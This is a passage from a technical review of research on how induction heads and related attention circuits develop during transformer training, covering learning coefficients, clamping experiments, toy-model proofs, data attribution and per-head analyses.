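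Previous-token heads use every token when attending from the next one, so Hoogland and colleagues' argument about unused weights in the regression model does not explain the fall here. They argue that if a head ignores a certain position no matter where it attends from, whatever it computes for that position has no effect on the output. A fixed attention pattern can leave some of a head's weights unused in this way, but they point out that the pattern of a previous-token head does not.

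Wang and colleagues have another candidate, that first-layer multigram heads lose some of their simple patterns. The cause of the fall is still unsettled.

### What one layer can do

The one-layer model shows which of these changes don't depend on a second layer. It was trained on the same kind of text with the same tokenizer, and its embedding matrices are the same size. In both models, the bigram score reaches a minimum at step 900, when the positional embedding starts to matter and the n-gram scores begin to improve. The early order of these changes is therefore not specific to models that later form induction heads.

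The two-layer model eventually moves beyond what one layer can do. Wang and colleagues compared its predictions with those of trained models with zero or one attention layers. The two-layer model first behaves like the model without attention, then like the one-layer model. It starts to diverge from the one-layer model around LM3, when its previous-token heads also begin to form.

The LLC curves of the two models differ at step 900, the milestone they share. The two-layer model's estimate rises both before and after this step, while the one-layer model's estimate finishes the fall that precedes the bump in the loss. So the same change in behavior can occur at a low point of the curve or partway up a rise.

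Part of the difference between the curves may come from the sampler. The one-layer estimates used a step size of 0.003 instead of 0.001 and a spring three times as stiff. On a quadratic loss, the one-layer sampling chains become unstable at a curvature of about 48, compared with 180 for the two-layer chains. Estimating both curves with the same settings would show whether the fall between steps 400 and 900 is a property of the model.

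### The same question in a simpler setting

*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) studied the order of learning in small attention-only transformers, using a task where the best possible predictions are known. The transformers trained on Markov chains, random sequences in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Each chain had two or three states, and each training sequence came from a chain with new transition probabilities, so the model had to work out these probabilities from the sequence itself.

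The two-layer models first gave every state the same probability. They then predicted each state according to how often it had occurred in the sequence so far, and their loss stayed almost level for a long time. The loss dropped quickly when they began to count which states had followed earlier occurrences of the current one. By then, the first layer attended to the previous state and the second layer attended to states that had followed earlier occurrences of the current state, as in an induction circuit. A one-layer model never reached this last stage.

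Edelman and colleagues call the last two strategies unigrams and bigrams, but their bigrams differ from those of LM1. The language model stores its bigrams in its weights and applies them to every text, while the Markov-chain model has to count pairs afresh in each sequence, as an induction head does. The orders in which the two models learn agree only in that a simpler rule comes before the two-layer circuit. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* cites two earlier studies, including one by Olsson and colleagues, in which language models formed induction heads after learning bigrams.

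In the Markov-chain work, the second half of the circuit may have started to form before the first. Edelman and colleagues analyzed a minimal model with only two sets of weights: a vector that determines how far back the first layer looks, and a matrix that determines which states the second layer matches. They calculated the effect of the first gradient step for two states and a uniform starting point. The matrix entries for matching identical states grew about four times as much as the others, so the second layer was already moving toward the solution. The first layer mostly learned to look at the current position, and the previous position became dominant only after a second step. They saw signs of the same order in the full transformer, though less clearly.

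In the language model, previous-token heads appear in LM3 and induction heads in LM4. This looks like the opposite order, but the heads are dated by their attention patterns, and an induction head can't show its pattern until the first layer provides the information it needs. Edelman and colleagues make this point about their own models. The second layer's weights could be close to their final values while its attention still looks completely different.

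The early K-composition is consistent with the second layer starting to learn well before LM4, but the score depends on the weights of both layers, so it doesn't show which of them changed. One could test this by forcing 0:1 and 0:4 to attend exactly to the previous token at checkpoints from LM2, then remeasuring the prefix-matching scores of 1:6 and 1:7. High scores would mean that the second layer could already do prefix matching once the first layer attended to the previous token accurately.

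Previous-token attention doesn't always lead to induction. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer models with MLPs on a fixed collection of Markov chains. Almost all of the models began by using the frequencies of single states. Those trained on a large collection then switched abruptly to counting pairs of states and formed induction heads, while those trained on a small one memorized the chains and used the context to identify the right one. The first layer learned to attend to the previous state in both cases, but the second layer of the memorizing models never developed the induction pattern. The previous-token attention that increased during LM3 could therefore have had several uses, including predicting n-grams, which these heads were already doing.

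An earlier stage does not necessarily help with the next one. In experiments by Edelman and colleagues, learning to count single states seems to have delayed the induction solution. They also trained transformers on chains in which all states are equally common in the long run, so that counting single states is useless. These models learned the induction solution much faster and had no long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of chain.

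## Which earlier steps are necessary for induction heads?

In the main run, bigrams, n-grams and previous-token heads all came before induction heads. That order fits three claims. The weakest is that a step came first. A stronger claim is that the finished circuit depends on the result of that step. The strongest is that learning the circuit depends on the step, so that without it induction heads would form much later or not at all.

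Each claim needs different evidence. Checkpoints from an ordinary run show the order in which the steps occur. Removing a component from a trained model shows whether the circuit needs it to work, but Barez and colleagues point out that this result holds only for that checkpoint and leaves open what caused the circuit to develop. To find out whether learning depends on a step, researchers have to block or supply that step during training. The answers can differ because a part that the circuit cannot work without may form last, and a step that speeds up learning may leave nothing that the circuit uses.

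### Previous-token information without a previous-token head

The keys of an induction head must contain the previous token's identity, and ablations in larger models are consistent with this. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removed eight previous-token heads from Pythia-1B, and the model's accuracy on a synthetic induction test fell from 4.05 percent to zero. Removing randomly chosen heads left it at 4.40 percent. In OLMo 1B, removing nine previous-token heads reduced accuracy from 1 percent to zero. These drops are small because both models did poorly on the test to begin with, and ablating a trained model does not show how the circuit formed.

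Olsson and colleagues intervened earlier, by changing the architecture before training. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at every position with the key at the position before it:

$$\tilde k_j = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}.$$

Each head learns its own $s$ between 0 and 1. In the Dursley example, if $s$ is close to 0, the key at "ley" is almost entirely the key computed from "urs", so a head at the second "urs" can match it without help from an earlier layer. The value still comes from "ley", so the head copies the right token.

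With this change, one-layer models showed the jump in ICL score that ordinary one-layer models never show, and models with two or more layers showed it earlier than usual. A model can therefore develop induction without learning a previous-token head or using K-composition, as long as the previous token's identity reaches the keys some other way.

The one-layer result also weakens the rival explanation that the phase change marks when a model first learns to compose layers in general, since a one-layer model has no layers to compose. The earlier jump in deeper models suggests that building the previous-token head normally accounts for part of the delay. That inference is less secure, because keys that contain two adjacent tokens also help with other patterns, so the change to the keys may have sped up more than induction. Olsson and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions about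 large models from this experiment, since other mechanisms could contribute there.

### Three parts that multiply

A more selective method is to supply one part of the circuit and let the model learn the rest, which Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) call clamping in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* From the first training step, they overwrite chosen activations with the values a working circuit would produce.

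Their two-layer attention-only transformers learned a small classification task. The model sees two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image from the same class as one of the first two. It has to give the matching label. Each sequence uses newly drawn labels, so the model cannot memorize which label belongs to which character.

The loss first leveled off at $\ln 2$, or 0.69. At this point the model gave equal probability to the two labels in the context and was right half the time. Then the loss dropped abruptly to nearly zero as induction heads formed.

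Singh and colleagues divided the circuit into three subcircuits. In the first, a head in layer one attends to the previous token and copies it forward. In the second, the induction head in layer two matches its query to that copied information. The third copies the attended label to the output. To keep the comparison simple, they ran the clamping experiments with only one active head in layer two.

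| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Fall in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Abrupt, over about 200,000 iterations |
| Previous-token attention only | First-layer copying, matching, label copying | Abrupt, with a similar profile |
| Whole first-layer part | Matching, label copying | Abrupt, over about 75,000 iterations |
| Label copying | First-layer part, matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
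| First-layer part and label copying | Matching | Closer to a smooth exponential |
| First-layer part and matching | Label copying | Smooth exponential |

Supplying perfect previous-token attention changed little on its own, so in this task the time needed to learn that attention pattern does not explain the abrupt drop. Label copying mattered more than earlier work had assumed. Most researchers had treated it as the easy part and concentrated on matching.

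Singh and colleagues explain the drop with a toy model in which the output is a product of three quantities. In its simplest form, with one number for each subcircuit, the loss is $\frac12(1-abc)^2$, and gradient descent changes $a$ at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt}=(1-abc)\,bc .$$

As long as $b$ and $c$ are small, improving $a$ barely lowers the loss, so $a$ hardly moves. The same holds for the other two. If all three start at 0.01, the product takes about 98 units of time to reach 0.1 and only 2 more to reach 0.9. The product reaches one half after 4.6 units if $c$ is fixed at 1, and after 0.7 units, with no plateau, if $b$ and $c$ are both fixed at 1.

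An abrupt drop can therefore result from gradual learning. Each part speeds up the learning of the others, and none has to be complete before the others can start. If one part appears first in the attention patterns, that may only mean it became detectable first.

The subcircuits also depend on different properties of the data. Increasing the number of image classes slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while increasing the number of labels slowed copying but not matching. Either change delayed the drop. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might likewise delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder. This is one reason to be careful when comparing the main run, which has 5,000 tokens, to models with vocabularies ten times as large.

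Their ablations show that inferring necessity from a trained model can be misleading. Removing any one second-layer head lowered accuracy by at most 1 percentage point. The strongest head alone reached 98 percent accuracy, and the other heads together reached about the same. Models with only one active second-layer head also learned the task, but more slowly. A head can therefore be useful even if removing it changes almost nothing, and a model doesn't need several induction heads to learn induction.

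### A model small enough for proofs

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a similar task mathematically. Each sequence consists of $N$ pairs of random vectors, an item and its label, followed by one of the items again. The model must produce that item's label. It has two attention layers and a linear output layer. Each attention layer appends its result to the residual stream instead of adding it, to keep different kinds of information separate.

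If the vectors have $D$ dimensions, this model has $28D^2$ weights. Muşat and colleagues prove that when training starts from zero and uses the whole data distribution at each step, the weight matrices always keep a simple structure that 19 numbers describe completely. In experiments with ordinary stochastic training, the final weights had this structure too, and only three of the 19 numbers became large:

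- $\alpha$, how strongly each label attends to the item just before it
- $\beta$, how strongly the final item attends to the label that has retrieved the same item
- $\gamma$, how strongly the output uses the retrieved label

Together, these three numbers make an induction head. The other 16 describe other ways to route information through the same two layers. When the team held those 16 at zero and trained only the three, the induction head emerged in almost the same way, slightly faster if anything, so none of the other routes helps it form.

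The team also proved that when only these three numbers are trainable, $\gamma$ passes one half first, then $\beta$, and finally $\alpha$ (previous-token attention). This is because the output is proportional to $\gamma$, so changing $\beta$ has no effect on the loss while $\gamma$ is zero. Similarly, previous-token attention affects the output only through matching, so changing $\alpha$ has no effect while $\beta$ is zero.

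An untrained second layer attends evenly to the whole context, so its output contains a little of the right label. Using this output lowers the loss slightly, so $\gamma$ grows, which takes time proportional to $N$. An untrained first layer also gives each label a faint trace of its own item, because the item is among the tokens it averages. This trace is enough for $\beta$ to start growing. Once matching and output are in place, sharpening the first layer lowers the loss a lot, so $\alpha$ grows quickly. The last two steps take time proportional to $N^2$.

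In the language model, by contrast, previous-token attention becomes visible first. The two orders are compatible because matching can develop in the weights before it is visible in any attention pattern. Edelman and colleagues' calculation for Markov chains also suggested this.

Under other assumptions, the components develop in a different order. In *Unveiling Induction Heads*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) studied transformers that learn Markov chains in which each token depends on several earlier ones. Their model has a feed-forward block between its two attention layers. They prove that training has three phases. First the feed-forward block learns which earlier positions are relevant, then each first-layer head settles on one of those positions, and finally the second attention layer develops. The first layer always attends to a fixed window of preceding tokens and ignores their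 content, so attention to earlier tokens is built in rather than learned.

Neither order holds for induction heads in general. Muşat and colleagues' proof also requires that the input vectors be orthogonal and that the final item always come from the last pair. It precisely describes one simple system and shows that training *can* build the circuit from the output backward.

### Are bigrams and n-grams a necessary stage?

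In the tasks used by Singh and colleagues and by Muşat and colleagues, item-label pairings change with every sequence, so a model would gain nothing by storing which token usually follows which. Induction heads still form, so gradient descent does not need an earlier bigram or n-gram stage to produce them. Muşat and colleagues found the same circuit in a more standard two-layer attention-only transformer trained on a version of their task.

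These experiments don't show that the earlier stages are useless in a language model. Holding the 16 numbers at zero, as Muşat and colleagues did, tests whether other attention routes help. It can't test whether n-grams help, since nothing in their simplified model could store bigrams when its items and labels are new random vectors each time.

Models trained on the synthetic tasks also start with things that a language model has to learn. In the simplified model, the token vectors are fixed and distinct from the start, and a fixed rule relates each label's position vector to that of its item. In a language model, learning bigrams could help by making tokens easier to tell apart, and learning n-grams could help by giving the model usable positions. Both could also hinder induction, because they offer easier ways to lower the loss. Counting single states seems to have delayed induction in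 this way in Edelman and colleagues' Markov-chain models.

One experiment comes closer to a test with language-like data. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Tatsuya Aoyama, Ethan Wilcox and Nathan Schneider generated some training texts by drawing every token from the same distribution, regardless of the previous token, so the source had no bigram statistics to learn. They then forced pairs of tokens to repeat within each sequence so that copying would still help predict the next token.

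With the highest rate of repetition, models learned to copy from context even though one token did not predict the next in their source. They completed repeated pairs accurately, and some of their heads directly raised the logit of the right token. Their prefix-matching scores remained low, however. The reason is unclear, but Aoyama and colleagues suggest that the heads may use a different mechanism. The result is evidence that copying does not require bigrams, but it does not quite show the same for the standard induction circuit.

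### Batch size, context length and timing

In their main experiments, Aoyama and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with 50 to 350 million parameters, all with MLPs, on ordinary web text. They also included six models from the Pythia family. To find when induction heads emerged, they tracked the highest prefix-matching score of any head during training and fitted the curve with three straight segments (flat, rising, and flat again). They defined emergence as the first bend, where the score starts to rise.

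Across 35 models, the best fit for the number of training steps was

$$U \approx e^{13.26}\,B^{-0.37}\,C^{-0.62},$$

with batch size $B$ and context length $C$ as before. (The slightly different exponents given earlier come from repeated runs of six settings.) Doubling the context length cuts the number of steps by about 35 percent. Model size made no detectable difference, even though the models ranged from 50 million to 7 billion parameters.

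The correlation between predicted and observed emergence, measured in tokens, was 0.986. That overstates the fit, because the number of tokens is $U\times B\times C$, so both the predicted and observed values include batch size and context length. A stricter check is to fit the formula on 28 models and predict the number of steps for the other seven. Over five such splits, the formula explained between 77 and 93 percent of the variation.

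For six settings, the team trained models with three random seeds. The averages, converted from their logarithms, show how widely the timing varies:

| Batch size | Context length | Steps before emergence | Tokens before emergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 21 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,700 | 28 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,200 | 53 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,900 | 94 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 127 million |
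| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 426 million |

The trigger for induction heads cannot be a fixed number of tokens or a fixed number of steps. The formula also begins to fail in the last two rows. It predicts that a fourfold increase in batch size cuts the number of steps by 40 percent, but from 128 to 512 the number fell by only 16 percent. The last figure is only approximate because the checkpoints at that stage were 100 million tokens apart.

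Predicting when induction heads form does not show which earlier steps they require. Aoyama and Wilcox previously found that batch size has a similar effect on when models acquire attention patterns that follow syntax. The formula may therefore describe the overall pace of training, with bigrams, n-grams and induction heads all appearing earlier or later together. Measuring when the earlier stages occur in the same 35 models would show whether the intervals between them stay in proportion.

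The effect of context length seems to contradict Muşat and colleagues' finding that longer contexts delay the induction head quadratically. But their model makes one prediction per sequence, so adding pairs only adds distractors. In a language model, a longer context also brings more predictions per step and more repeated text. Aoyama and colleagues think these benefits outweigh the greater difficulty of finding the right token at first, but eventually level off, after which that difficulty could delay emergence. They saw signs of this reversal at their longest contexts but could not confirm the cause.

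### What the text has to contain

The team separated the effect of repetition from that of context length by keeping the context at 64 tokens and selecting passages of web text according to whether any pair of tokens occurred twice. When more passages had a repeated pair, the prefix-matching score rose faster and ended higher, but the time of emergence did not shift significantly. When only 30 percent of the passages contained a repeat, no induction heads formed. These models were still trained on natural text, with its usual bigrams and longer sequences, so exposure to those statistics is not sufficient for induction heads to form.

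The team then varied the frequency and reliability of repetition independently, in artificial text based on real bigram frequencies. Frequency is the share of positions whose token has already occurred in the sequence. Reliability is the share of these repeats that are followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. The second A and the second E are followed by the same tokens as before, but the second B is not and the second F ends the sequence, so the reliability is two out of four, or 0.5.

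Across 60 combinations, the boundary between models with and without induction heads was close to

$$\text{reliability}=0.156\times\text{frequency}^{-0.378}.$$

The required reliability falls from about 0.37 at a repeat frequency of 0.1 to about 0.16 at a frequency of 0.9. Reliability matters more than the number of repeats. This makes sense because the circuit predicts the same continuation as before, and that prediction is often wrong when repeats are unreliable.

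The boundary doesn't apply directly to natural text. With a context of 64 tokens, the web text in the main experiments had an average frequency of 0.17 and a reliability of 0.07. Models trained on this text formed induction heads, even though the boundary at that frequency is a reliability of about 0.30. A likely reason is that the artificial text applies the same repetition rate to every token. In natural text, names and technical terms repeat much more reliably than common words, so text with a low average can still contain many good opportunities to copy. Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether their uniform rate is a sensible simulation of natural language.

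Repetition also isn't enough if copying doesn't reduce the loss. The Hapax model of Şahin and colleagues was trained on text with repeated pairs but got no training signal for completing them, and it formed hardly any strong induction heads. Together with the selected web text, this is the clearest evidence of a precondition for learning induction heads in natural-language models: the training text must contain repeated pairs, and completing them must reduce the loss.

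### A sudden rise from evenly spread data

If repeated text drives the circuit's formation, one might expect a burst of especially useful text just before the prefix-matching score jumps. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for such text in the training data of four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. For each training sample $z$, they estimated how giving it more weight would change a head's behavior:

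$$I(z)=-\nabla \ell(z)^{T}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla f .$$

Here $\ell(z)$ is the loss on the sample, $f$ is a score for the head, and $H$ is an approximation of the Hessian. All three are restricted to the head's weights. The influence is large if a training step on $z$ would move those weights in a direction that raises the score.

The most influential samples were full of repetition, such as XML, LaTeX, database records and meaningless strings of repeated characters. To test their effect, the team retrained the models through the period in which the heads form. Leaving out the gradients of the most influential samples, at most 10 percent of the total, delayed or suppressed the induction heads, and duplicating these samples made the heads form faster. Removing or duplicating random samples had no such effect. The models still ended with similar scores, so the selected samples affect how quickly the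 heads form, but no small set of them is necessary.

When Chen, Luo and Pan grouped the samples by training step, the influential ones were spread evenly across steps, even though the induction score jumped. They also replaced the influential samples from steps 1,400 to 1,500, when induction heads emerge, with influential samples from earlier or later steps. Every replacement worked better than random text. The score continued to rise even with 95 percent of the samples masked at random.

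The even spread rules out a lucky run of text as the cause of the jump. It is otherwise less surprising than it seems, because the formula scores samples using one set of weights, and repetitive text should turn up at a steady rate in a shuffled dataset. The model's response to such text changes during the jump. A product of three subcircuits behaves this way, since the same data have little effect while every part is weak and a large effect once the parts begin to work together.

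Chen, Luo and Pan propose that the circuit forms by steady accumulation, and that the jump comes when the number of training tokens reaches a critical threshold. A general token threshold is hard to reconcile with Aoyama and colleagues' results, in which the number of tokens before emergence varied twentyfold. Masking 95 percent of the samples is similar to using a batch one-twentieth the size. By the formula, that should multiply the number of steps by about three rather than twenty, so continued growth under masking is what one would expect even without a threshold. (The formula is not exact for these models either. For Pythia's batch size and context length it gives about 400 steps, though it dates the first bend in the score, which may come well before the main rise.)

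The timing of data can still matter. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* argues that a sample's influence depends on the model's stage and can peak or change sign during a transition. In a small linear network that learned to classify plants and animals, examples of dogs helped with sparrows while the network was separating animals from plants, but hurt later, when it had to separate mammals from birds. Removing a sample briefly did the most damage when its measured influence was highest. In language models, the influence of induction patterns also changed abruptly around known transitions. These findings are compatible with the even spread of useful samples across the dataset, because they concern how the effect of one sample changes during training.

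### How much is established for language models?

Applied to the sequence of events in the main run, this evidence supports only a few of the possible preconditions:

| Earlier step or condition | Order in the main run | Does the circuit need it to work? | Does a language model need it to learn the circuit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated pairs that reward copying | Present in the text throughout | No | Yes, at least for strong induction heads |
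| Previous token's identity in the keys | Previous-token attention rises from step 6,500 | Yes | Yes, but altered keys can supply it |
| Position information | Matters from about step 900 | Yes, for a previous-token head | Probably, but not necessarily this early |
| Bigrams and n-grams | Learned before step 6,500 | No known role | Unknown; not needed in synthetic tasks |
| Early K-composition | Rises from about step 900 | The final link is essential | Unknown whether it has to start early |

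Training has to produce every part that the induction circuit needs, but not necessarily in advance. The induction pattern depends on previous-token heads, so some of the observed order follows from the circuit's design. But that design doesn't require these heads to mature thousands of steps earlier, and in Muşat and colleagues' model they are the last part to form.

In natural text, the only evidence that induction heads depend on learning bigrams and n-grams is that models learn those first. They are easier to learn and affect more tokens, so a model would probably learn them early even if they contributed nothing to induction. A direct test would have to slow n-gram learning in a language model without removing the repeated text that makes copying useful, and check whether induction heads form later, at the same time, or sooner.

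## What do learning coefficients of single heads show?

Wang and colleagues estimated a separate learning coefficient for each of the 16 attention heads in the main training run, because the whole-model estimate gives only one number per checkpoint and cannot show which heads account for a rise or fall. The coefficient follows different curves for heads with different functions, and the two induction heads form at different times within the same stage.

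### One head, one kind of text

There are two ways to refine the LLC, and they can be combined. A weight-refined LLC covers only some of the weights, such as those of one head, with the rest fixed at their checkpoint values. A data-refined LLC uses the loss on a chosen kind of text, such as program code, instead of the training text.

The learning coefficient of a single head is still defined in bits per halving, and only the volume changes. Here $v$ denotes the weights of one head, $u$ the rest of the model's weights, and $\ell'$ the loss on the chosen text. With $u$ fixed at its checkpoint value $u^*$, the volume consists of the settings $v$ near the checkpoint's $v^*$ for which $\ell'(u^*,v)$ is within $\epsilon$ of its value at the checkpoint. About 33,000 weights vary, instead of 3.4 million.

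Both kinds of refined estimate require only small changes to the sampler. For a weight-refined estimate, SGLD updates only the head's own weights. For a data-refined estimate, the gradients and the average loss are both computed on the chosen text. Wang and colleagues used the same settings as in their remeasurement of the whole model, including $n\beta=30$.

The LLCs of single heads do not add up to the LLC of the whole model. For example, the loss $(w_1w_2-1)^2$ has an LLC of 1/2 at the point where both weights are 1, because a decrease in $w_2$ can offset an increase in $w_1$. With $w_2$ fixed, the loss is $(w_1-1)^2$, which also has an LLC of 1/2, and fixing $w_1$ instead gives the same value. The two parts sum to 1, twice the value for the whole. Freezing the rest of the model similarly prevents heads from compensating for each other, such as a previous-token head and the induction head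 that reads its output. In the main run, the heads' final estimates lie roughly between 20 and 50 and add up to several hundred, while the whole-model estimate stays below 200.

### Sorting heads by their curves

Checking whether the curves are meaningful requires knowing what each head does. Attention patterns reveal the roles of five heads. Heads 0:1 and 0:4 are previous-token heads, 1:6 and 1:7 are induction heads, and 0:5 attends almost entirely to the current token.

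Wang and colleagues also ablated each head by replacing its output with its average. They collected the 1,000 predictions that worsened most in a large sample of training text. A program then checked whether each completed a repeated sequence, a bracket, a skip n-gram or an n-gram, in that order, and the team read through them by hand. The results fit the labels of the previous-token and induction heads. The other 11 heads mostly help with multigrams. Head 1:0, for instance, specializes in numbers and prices, and 1:4 in phrases from news articles, such as "Associated Press". For head 1:5, 98 percent of the predictions close a bracket or a quotation mark.

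The team then grouped the heads of each layer by their curves alone, using K-means, which puts nearby curves in the same cluster. Each curve combined the head's estimates on the Pile and on code from GitHub. With two clusters, the second layer split into the two induction heads and the six multigram heads. With three clusters, the first layer split into the two previous-token heads, the current-token head and the five multigram heads.

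That is a good match. A random choice of two heads out of eight would pick the induction heads one time in 28, and a random division of the first layer into groups of one, two and five would be right one time in 168. But these odds treat the number and size of the clusters as fixed, and the researchers chose the number by eye after trying two to five clusters per layer. This gave them some freedom to improve the match, though probably not enough to produce it.

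The result in the second layer is also more robust than the one in the first. Three of the four clustering algorithms that Wang and colleagues tried separated the induction heads from the rest. The fourth, which can stretch or compress the time axis when comparing curves, grouped the bracket-matching heads 1:3 and 1:5 with the induction heads. In the first layer, only two algorithms found the three types. The other two grouped the current-token head with the previous-token heads and split the multigram heads, and this grouping scores better on two of the three standard measures of cluster quality. Wang and colleagues think these measures are unreliable with only eight curves per layer. They may be right, but without reliable measures there is no neutral way to choose between the groupings.

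The labels also describe what each head does at the end of training. The previous-token heads started out on simple n-grams, so a curve labeled "previous-token head" includes the period before the head became one.

In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) later used susceptibilities to separate multigram heads from induction heads in the same architecture. Their measurement builds on the refined LLC, so the two measurements are not fully independent.

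### Is a lower value a shorter description?

Both induction heads end training with lower learning coefficients than most of the multigram heads in their layer. The bracket-matching heads also have low coefficients. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a difference in description length. An induction head applies one rule to every token, so it should take little information to specify, whereas a multigram head has to store its patterns one by one.

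If that is right, multigram heads that store more patterns should have higher learning coefficients, and they do. The number of different patterns found for each head explains 78 percent of the variation in final values in the first layer and 81 percent in the second, though this is based on only five heads in the first layer and six in the second. The patterns were counted in the 1,000 worst-affected predictions for each head, so the counts measure how varied those predictions are and may miss much of what a head has stored.

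*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) gives some theoretical support for reading a lower learning coefficient as a shorter description. Urdshals and colleagues consider a sender who transmits a dataset in two parts, first a description of a model and then the data encoded with that model. If a large volume of weights makes nearly the same predictions, the sender can specify the weights less precisely, which shortens the description. The best precision depends on the number of samples $n$. They prove that a code of this kind exists whose extra length, compared with a code based on the true distribution, has the same leading term as the free energy formula, $\lambda\log n$, where $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. In Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, they also found that a higher estimated LLC went with less compressible weights. When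 they compressed the models by storing each weight with fewer bits, the relationship was linear over much of training.

The discussion so far concerns whole models. A single head's description length is measured given the rest of the model, which the receiver must already have. An induction head's rule is simple partly because a previous-token head has already added information about the preceding token to each position.

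The sizes of the estimates are a bigger problem. Dividing them by $n\beta=30$ shows that perturbing a single head's weights raises the average loss by about 0.7 to 1.7 nats, while replacing a second-layer head's output with its average raises it by at most about 0.2 nats. Perturbing a head is therefore much more harmful than removing what it computes, presumably because the perturbed head writes misleading information into the residual stream. The estimate must depend on how much a perturbed head can raise the loss as well as on what the head has learned.

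A head's learning coefficient also depends on the text used to measure it. When Wang and colleagues switched from the Pile to GitHub code, the values rose for the induction heads and fell for the second-layer multigram heads. They had predicted both changes, because code is full of repeated names and syntax but contains fewer of the phrases that multigram heads store. Comparing values across datasets can therefore help identify what a head does. But the higher value on code does not mean that an induction head follows a longer rule there.

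The theoretical coefficient would not necessarily change either. If the model's predictions were exactly right in every context, making some contexts up to ten times more common would multiply the excess loss at nearby weights by at most ten, which would leave the exponent unchanged. Real checkpoints' predictions are not exactly right, so the true coefficient may well differ between the Pile and GitHub. But an estimate made with large perturbations would rise on code anyway, because the head's predictions matter more often there. I would treat the values as a measure of how much predicting a kind of text depends on a head's exact weights, and description length as one of several things that affect it.

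### Two induction heads, several thousand steps apart

Heads 1:6 and 1:7 end training with almost the same learning coefficient on the Pile, but 1:6 ends with a much higher one on GitHub code. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that 1:6 specializes in the kinds of repetition common in code. They also ablated each head and looked at which predictions worsened most. Those for 1:6 involved more punctuation and special characters, while those for 1:7 looked more like ordinary prose.

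Each GitHub curve rises steeply and then peaks, but the steepest point and the peak both come several thousand steps later for head 1:6 than for head 1:7. If the peak marks when a head has matured, 1:7 matures first.

Ablation is a way to check this without learning coefficients. Replacing the output of 1:7 with its average stops that head from helping the model use context, so any remaining improvement in the ICL score must come from elsewhere, mainly from 1:6. The team computed the score at checkpoints throughout training, first with 1:7 ablated and then with 1:6 ablated. The fall in the score coincided with the GitHub peak of 1:6 when 1:7 was ablated, and with the earlier peak of 1:7 when 1:6 was ablated. The team also estimated one coefficient for the weights of both heads together, and its peak on GitHub code coincided with the end of the fall in the intact model's ICL score.

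The agreement is judged by eye from plotted curves of one run. Still, the ablations and the coefficients are different measurements, and both put the two heads in the same order. Hoogland and colleagues had already seen the two heads' prefix-matching scores start to rise at different times, which fits these results in one respect.

LM4 is therefore a single stage in the whole-model curve, but two heads form during it. They form several thousand steps apart, which is a large part of the stage's 8,500 steps, yet the whole-model estimate has no plateau between them. A rise between two plateaus can thus include the formation of more than one component. The individual heads' curves on the Pile would also have shown the staggering less clearly. Seeing it this clearly required estimating the learning coefficient for one head's weights on text where that head matters a lot.

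### Simple patterns move between layers

Some second-layer heads other than induction heads come to depend on the first layer. Wang and colleagues suspected that predicting complicated multigrams also requires both layers to work together, and that learning to do so might displace simpler patterns the heads had stored earlier.

To track the simple patterns, they used a trained one-layer model as the standard of correctness. The text still came from the Pile, but the loss now measured how far the two-layer model's predictions were from those of the one-layer model:

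$$\Big\langle D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{one-layer}}\,\Vert\,p_{\text{two-layer}}\big)\Big\rangle .$$

The average is over all positions in the sampled texts, each $p$ is a model's probabilities for the next token, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two models agree. (The published formula starts with a minus sign, evidently carried over from the ordinary loss. With that sign, the loss would fall as the models disagreed more.) A one-layer model can learn only bigrams and skip-trigrams, so a head should score high on this measure if its weights matter for those.

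Early in training, the new curves resemble the ordinary ones. The two sets diverge around LM3, when the values for first-layer multigram heads begin to fall and those for second-layer heads rise. In LM5 the values for second-layer multigram heads also fall, but much less. Wang and colleagues conclude that the first-layer heads are losing information about simple patterns, while second-layer heads gain it for a time.

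The previous-token, current-token and induction heads also show large declines relative to their ordinary curves. These declines are easy to explain, because the heads helped with simple multigrams at step 8,500 and served other functions by the end of training. The decline in the first-layer multigram heads is more surprising, since ablations suggest that they are involved in multigrams throughout training.

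Individual patterns do seem to move between heads. At step 8,500, head 0:0 helps predict "ago" in phrases like "years ago". By the end of training, the second-layer head 1:0 does this, and 0:0 helps only with the "ago" that finishes words such as "Santiago". The predictions most affected by head 0:7 at first include words like "Fitzgerald" and "transactions", but none of these are among them at the end. The completion of "more … than" also moves from 0:7 to head 1:1. However, these examples come from lists of the 1,000 most affected predictions, and a pattern can drop off such a list because others have become more important.

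The curves have another possible explanation. The two-layer model starts to surpass the one-layer model around LM3. From then on, training moves its predictions away from the one-layer model's, so the checkpoint is less and less likely to be near a minimum of this loss. Some perturbations will then bring the two models' predictions closer together, which lowers the estimate even if a head has lost no information. This could account for part of the decline, but it does not obviously explain why first-layer values fall while second-layer values rise.

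### A circuit for nested brackets

Wang and colleagues propose that the first-layer multigram heads come to support the second-layer multigram heads by passing information to them. They call this combination the multigram circuit, and they tested one part of it, the input to the bracket-matching head 1:5.

They wrote synthetic sentences in which the model had to close either a parenthesis alone or both a parenthesis and a quotation inside it. Ablating head 1:5 sharply raised the loss on the closing token in both cases. This confirms that the head matters, but it doesn't show where the head gets its information.

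The second test used path patching, which breaks one route through the network and leaves the others intact:

1. Run the model with the outputs of all the first-layer multigram heads replaced by their averages, and save what 1:5 then produces.
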